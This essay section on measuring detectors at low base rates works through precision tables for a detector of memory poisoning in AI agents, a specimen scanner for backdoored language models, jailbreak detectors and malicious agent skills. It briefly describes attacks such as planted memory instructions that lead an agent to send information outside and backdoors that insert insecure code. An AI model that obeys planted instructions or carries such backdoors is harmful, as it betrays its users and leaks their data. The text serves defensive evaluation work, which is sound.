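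Work on hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, provides a good example of the sixth item. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) tested detectors that flag individual logic gates, on a set with 157 harmless gates for every malicious one. Their main detector had a precision of 48% and raised 4.74 false flags per 1,000 gates. An older method they rebuilt had a precision of 11% and raised 35.0 false flags per 1,000 gates. At 4.74 per 1,000, a chip with a million gates would produce about 4,700 false flags. If its trojan were no bigger than the 72 or so malicious gates in the test set, precision would be about 1%. Readers could calculate the 4,700 directly from the false flags per 1,000 gates, but they couldn't work out either figure from the 48% alone.

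### A published precision table

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) gives a table of precision at several base rates. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an instruction in an AI agent's stored notes, for example to send information to an outside address, and the agent later retrieves and obeys it. Leong's detector reads the log of the agent's tool calls and, in effect, flags an innocent session whenever the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends an email.

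Leong ran 13 language models through 4,160 innocent sessions. The detector flagged 24.7% of them when using memory was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. The full table covers seven FPRs and five base rates, all with a TPR of 98%. These are some of its precision figures:

| FPR | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97% | 8.9% | 50% | 92% |
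| 24.7% | 0.04% | 0.40% | 3.9% | 31% |
| 57.6% | 0.02% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.98% | 9.8% |

Readers can find the column for their own base rate and see that the detector is unusable by itself at either measured FPR. The 3.9% means about 25 false alerts for every true one, not 26 as Leong writes, because the 26 includes the true alert. The top row is hypothetical. Leong measured the 98% at the detector's actual threshold, and nothing suggests that the detector could still reach 98% at an FPR of 1%.

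The table has no uncertainty intervals, and its two measured rows don't show the large differences between models. Models that habitually check their memory before acting had FPRs of 76% to 100%, while several others, including GPT-4o, had 0%. A single model's FPR may also change with its tools. GPT-4.1 also had an FPR of 0%, but with a different memory-search tool it searched before sending in 82.5% of innocent sessions.

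Leong's work also shows why a report should describe its clean cases. The first version of the study measured the FPR on sessions in which an attack had failed, which is a poor guide to the FPR on ordinary traffic. A rule added later, which flagged only emails to outside addresses, seemed to separate attacks from innocent sessions perfectly, because all the emails in the innocent test sessions went to colleagues. Leong then ran tasks that required writing to clients, vendors and auditors, and the combined rule flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails, or 45%.

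Intervals need the same care. In another of Leong's experiments, the event of interest occurred in none of 141 successful attacks, which suggested an upper limit of 2.7% on its rate. But those attacks came from only nine set-ups, and counting set-ups instead of attacks raises the limit to 30%.

### A specimen

Here is a complete report on an invented scanner that looks for backdoors in language models uploaded to a public repository.

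| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One model, scanned once |
| Backdoored models | 200, trained by the developers: 100 repeat a fixed phrase, 60 insert insecure code, 40 promote a product |
| Clean models | 3,000 random uploads: 2,400 ordinary fine-tunes, 450 merged or compressed models, 150 trained to give stock replies |
| Threshold | The score that one of 1,000 other random uploads exceeded, fixed before the test |
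| TPR | 184 of 200, or 92% (95% interval 87% to 95%) |
| TPR by kind | Fixed phrase 99 of 100, insecure code 54 of 60, product promotion 31 of 40 |
| FPR | 6 of 3,000, or 0.20% (95% interval 0.073% to 0.43%) |
| FPR by kind | Ordinary 1 of 2,400, merged or compressed 1 of 450, stock replies 4 of 150 |

| Base rate | Precision | Precision across the FPR interval | Flags per 10,000 models | False flags per 10,000 models |
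|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 68% to 93% | 112 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% | 17% to 56% | 29 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4% | 2.1% to 11% | 21 | 20 |

AUROC: 0.994.

The developers examined the six flagged uploads by hand and found no backdoor. They presume the other uploads are clean. The six flagged uploads come from six different base models, and the intervals are calculated on the assumption that errors are independent.

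On the test set, 184 of 190 flags are true positives, a precision of 97%. If a paper reported only this figure and the AUROC, a buyer would not learn from it that two-thirds of the flags would be false positives at a base rate of one in 1,000.

At that base rate, the uncertainty in the FPR means that anywhere from a sixth to more than half of the flags could be true, and there could be between 7 and 43 false flags per 10,000 models. Across the whole TPR interval, precision varies only from 30% to 32%.

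From the breakdown by kind, a buyer can see where the scanner performs worst. Models trained to give stock replies are 5% of the clean models but account for four of the six false flags. In a repository where they were 10%, the FPR would be about 0.33%, and precision at a base rate of one in 1,000 would fall from 32% to 22%. A buyer who mainly fears backdoors that promote products should expect the scanner to miss more than a fifth of them.

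### How three sets of recommendations differ

Three of the studies discussed earlier end with advice on evaluation. They agree that AUROC alone is not enough, but they differ on what to report with it.

| | Arp and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues | Tehabsim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main figures | Precision, recall and the curve of one against the other | Precision at a fixed threshold, and average precision weighted to a stated base rate | FPR on realistic traffic, and TPR at a stated low FPR |
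| Base rate | Discuss false positives in relation to it | State several, such as 1% to 10% | None |
| Threshold | Set on separate validation data | Set without test data | Set on clean cases like those in use |
| Breakdown by kind | Discuss the data's limits | FPR by kind of clean case, TPR by kind of attack | TPR by kind of attack |
| AUROC | Useful for comparisons, preferably over tolerable FPRs only | Report it with the other figures | Complementary |

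The biggest difference concerns the base rate. Tehabsim and colleagues ask for an FPR that a service can sustain, but they don't compute precision. That is reasonable for a chatbot operator who knows how many refusals users will accept but not how many prompts are jailbreaks. However, they call a 1% FPR the stricter, deployment-oriented setting. At that FPR and a base rate of one in 1,000, even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of only 9%. A row of precision figures would have made this clear.

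Abbasi and colleagues state a range of base rates, but its lower end, 1%, is high for many uses. They explain that they chose this limit because of the size of their test set. But their formula works at any base rate, and they use it to give one detector's precision at 0.1%. It seems better to extend the range below 1% and use the interval to show how uncertain the result is.

The studies also set their thresholds in different ways. In their main tests, Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold at the score that catches 80% of known attacks, and the number of false alarms follows from that choice. Tehabsim and colleagues instead fix the share of clean cases flagged, which determines the TPR. Their method has a practical advantage for rare events because a team can repeat it on its own traffic without any examples of attacks.

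Resetting the threshold doesn't fix a detector whose scores no longer separate the classes, however. When Abbasi and colleagues tested on a kind of work whose tools were not in the detectors' training data, the FPR of their logistic regression rose to between 50% and 72%. Resetting its threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the original share of alerts lowered the FPR to between 22% and 31%, which is still far too high. With the neural network, the same procedure at a 2% attack rate cut the TPR to between 12% and 27%.

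Arp and colleagues tell researchers to ask which measures would help someone running the system, and decline to give general guidelines. They also recommend comparing every detector with simple alternatives. Abbasi and colleagues want a baseline that reads only the text, to show whether a benchmark is too easy, and Tehabsim and colleagues want results from several sets of reference data. A base-rate calculation can't replace these checks, because it takes the measured TPR and FPR as given.

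### Where a base rate can come from

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to examine a random sample. If a team reads 3,000 agent sessions and finds three hijacks, the base rate is about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. If it finds none, the base rate is probably below 0.1%, and a detector with the specimen's TPR and FPR would then have a precision of at most about 32%. However, reading 3,000 sessions at five minutes each takes 250 hours, and there may be no reliable way to check whole models for backdoors.

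It is cheaper to use a detector's flags and correct for its errors. The share of cases flagged is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and solving for π gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the specimen scanner flags 30 of 10,000 new uploads, or 0.30%. The estimated base rate is (0.30% − 0.20%) / (92% − 0.20%), or about 0.11%. Because most of the flags are false, the flag rate is close to the FPR, and a small error in the FPR changes the estimate a lot. If the FPR is at the lower limit of its interval, 0.073%, the estimate rises to 0.25%, and if it is at the upper limit, 0.43%, the estimate becomes negative. The method is therefore nearly useless when the FPR is larger than the base rate, unless the researchers know the FPR very precisely.

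*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate turns negative whenever the share flagged is below the FPR. The usual response is to replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the method to estimate how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points, and sets the estimate to zero whenever its classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. That 3.2% is the classifier's measured FPR, based on only three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

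Replacing negative estimates with zero biases the results upward, because it raises the lowest estimates and leaves the high ones unchanged. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) ran 10,000 simulations of antibody surveys. When at most 5% of people had antibodies and the test's FPR was 5% or more, the method overestimated the true share, largely because of this replacement. At a true share of 1% and an FPR of 1%, the usual 95% intervals contained the true share only 90% or 91% of the time.

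An interval for the base rate has to account for uncertainty in the TPR, the FPR and the share flagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by resampling all three. As with an interval for the FPR alone, resampling fails if the test recorded no false positives, because every resample then has an FPR of zero. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) instead combines the distributions behind exact binomial intervals for the three rates, which allow for a nonzero FPR even when the test recorded no false positives.

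When a detector flags nothing, a report can still put a probable upper limit on the base rate if the TPR is known. With a TPR of 20% and no flags in 1,000 sessions, the share flagged is probably below 0.3%, so the base rate is probably below 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that monitored agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, which is too strong when the TPR is known. But the paper is right not to correct its own figure, because its 20% is a share of failure patterns and the calculation needs a share of individual turns in the conversation.

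Correction works much better when the event is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned 31,132 skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do, and flagged 26.1%. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the scanner had a precision of 86.7% and a TPR of 82.5%. If those figures hold for the whole collection, the true share is 26.1% × 86.7% / 82.5%, or about 27%. The correction is small because false flags and misses nearly cancel.

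But according to the paper, that 27% combines deliberate attacks with careless programming and ambiguous cases. Only 5.2% of the skills had severe signs suggesting malicious intent. A team whose detector targets deliberate attacks needs a base rate for those attacks alone. The researchers also couldn't analyse 17.3% of the skills because these had disappeared, and they suspect that many of them were malicious.

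The same calculation (share flagged × precision / TPR) is useful for rare events if people can check the flags. Suppose investigators confirm nine of the specimen scanner's 30 flags. The base rate is 9 / (0.92 × 10,000), or about 0.10%, with an interval from roughly 0.045% to 0.19%. This interval is much narrower than the one from the unchecked flags because the calculation no longer uses the FPR. It still assumes that the TPR measured on the developers' own backdoors applies to real ones. If the TPR on real backdoors is half as high, the base rate is twice as high.

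When none of these methods is possible, the researchers can state a range and give their reasons for it.

### When a flag is worth reviewing

Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what a review costs and what it can save. A flag is worth reviewing when

precision > cost of a review / loss avoided by confirming a true flag

Suppose it costs $500 to check a flagged model, and confirming a backdoor avoids $50,000 of damage. Flags are then worth checking if their precision is above 1%. The specimen scanner's flags exceed that limit even at a base rate of one in 10,000, where their precision is 4.4%. If confirming a backdoor avoids only $5,000 of damage, the limit rises to 10%, and the flags are worth checking at a base rate of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000.

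The rule applies to each group of flags as well as to the average. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the scanner's TPR from 92% to 95% and its FPR from 0.2% to 2%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, overall precision would be 4.5%, still above the 1% limit. But per 10,000 models, the change would add 0.3 true flags and 180 false ones. Checking the extra flags would cost about $90,000 and avoid about $15,000 of damage on average, so the team should keep the higher threshold.

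Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, combines these considerations in one number. If t is the lowest precision at which a flag is worth reviewing, then:

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t / (1 − t)

The first term is the share of cases that are true flags. The second is the share that are false flags, each weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true flag. When t is 1%, 99 false flags cancel out one true flag. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the scanner's net benefit is equivalent to 9.0 true flags and no false flags per 10,000 models. With the lower threshold it would be 7.5, which confirms that the higher threshold is better.

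If t is 10% and the base rate is one in 10,000, the net benefit is −1.3 per 10,000, so the team would do better to ignore the scanner. The formula leaves out the cost of running the scan, which can matter when the benefit is small. It also assumes that the team can review every flag. A team without time for that should start with the highest-scoring flags.

### Correcting a predicted probability

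Some detectors give a probability instead of a yes or no. If a detector's probabilities were right at one base rate, π₀, they will be wrong at another, π₁. The correction uses odds:

corrected odds = reported odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose the developers calibrated a scanner on data with one backdoored model for every 15 clean ones, and it gives a new upload a 60% probability of being backdoored. The reported odds are 1.5. If the true base rate is one in 1,000, the corrected odds are 1.5 × (1/999) / (1/15), or 0.0225, which is a probability of 2.2%.

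The team can compare this with the limit from the cost rule. At a limit of 1%, the upload is worth checking, as is any other upload with a reported probability above about 40%. The team could therefore set the threshold there and skip the correction.

The formula assumes that the original probabilities were well calibrated and that the cases within each class haven't changed. It also requires a known π₀, which is usually unavailable when someone asks a language model how likely an attack is.

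### Objections

Researchers who don't know the base rate can report precision over a range of base rates, though they may be inclined to leave it out. A range is more informative than a single figure from a balanced test set, which assumes a base rate of 50% and is almost certainly wrong about it. If there is no room for a range, they can report the base rate at which half the flags would be true, which is FPR / (TPR + FPR). For the specimen scanner, it is 0.22%, or about one in 460. Users then only have to judge whether backdoors are more or less common than that among the models they scan.

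An attacker can also change the base rate, but this doesn't affect the number of false flags per 10,000 clean cases or the TPR for each kind of attack, so a report that includes these figures remains useful. An attacker might instead send harmless cases designed to set off the detector, which raises the FPR rather than the base rate. This is another reason to report the FPR on clean cases that resemble attacks.

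Benchmark organisers usually need one number to rank entries. They could fix a reference base rate and rank detectors by, say, the highest TPR at which at least half the flags would be true. At a base rate of one in 1,000, confirming that a detector with a TPR of 90% meets this standard takes more than 3,300 clean cases with no false alarms. If a benchmark has far fewer clean cases, AUROC is the better choice, as long as nobody treats the winner's score as evidence that its alarms will be mostly true.

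A severe enough event can justify very low precision. If confirming a backdoor avoids $10 million of damage and a check costs $500, the cost rule requires a precision of only 0.005%. But the rule assumes that reviewers have the time and stay attentive. At a base rate of one in 1,000 and the lower of its two measured FPRs, Leong's detector would flag about a quarter of all sessions, or about 250 for each real attack. Reviewers who read that many innocent sessions may well miss the real one. The rule also assumes that reviewers can recognise a true positive. If an analyst can't confirm a correct flag because the scanner recovered no trigger, the flag avoids no loss unless the team discards the model anyway.
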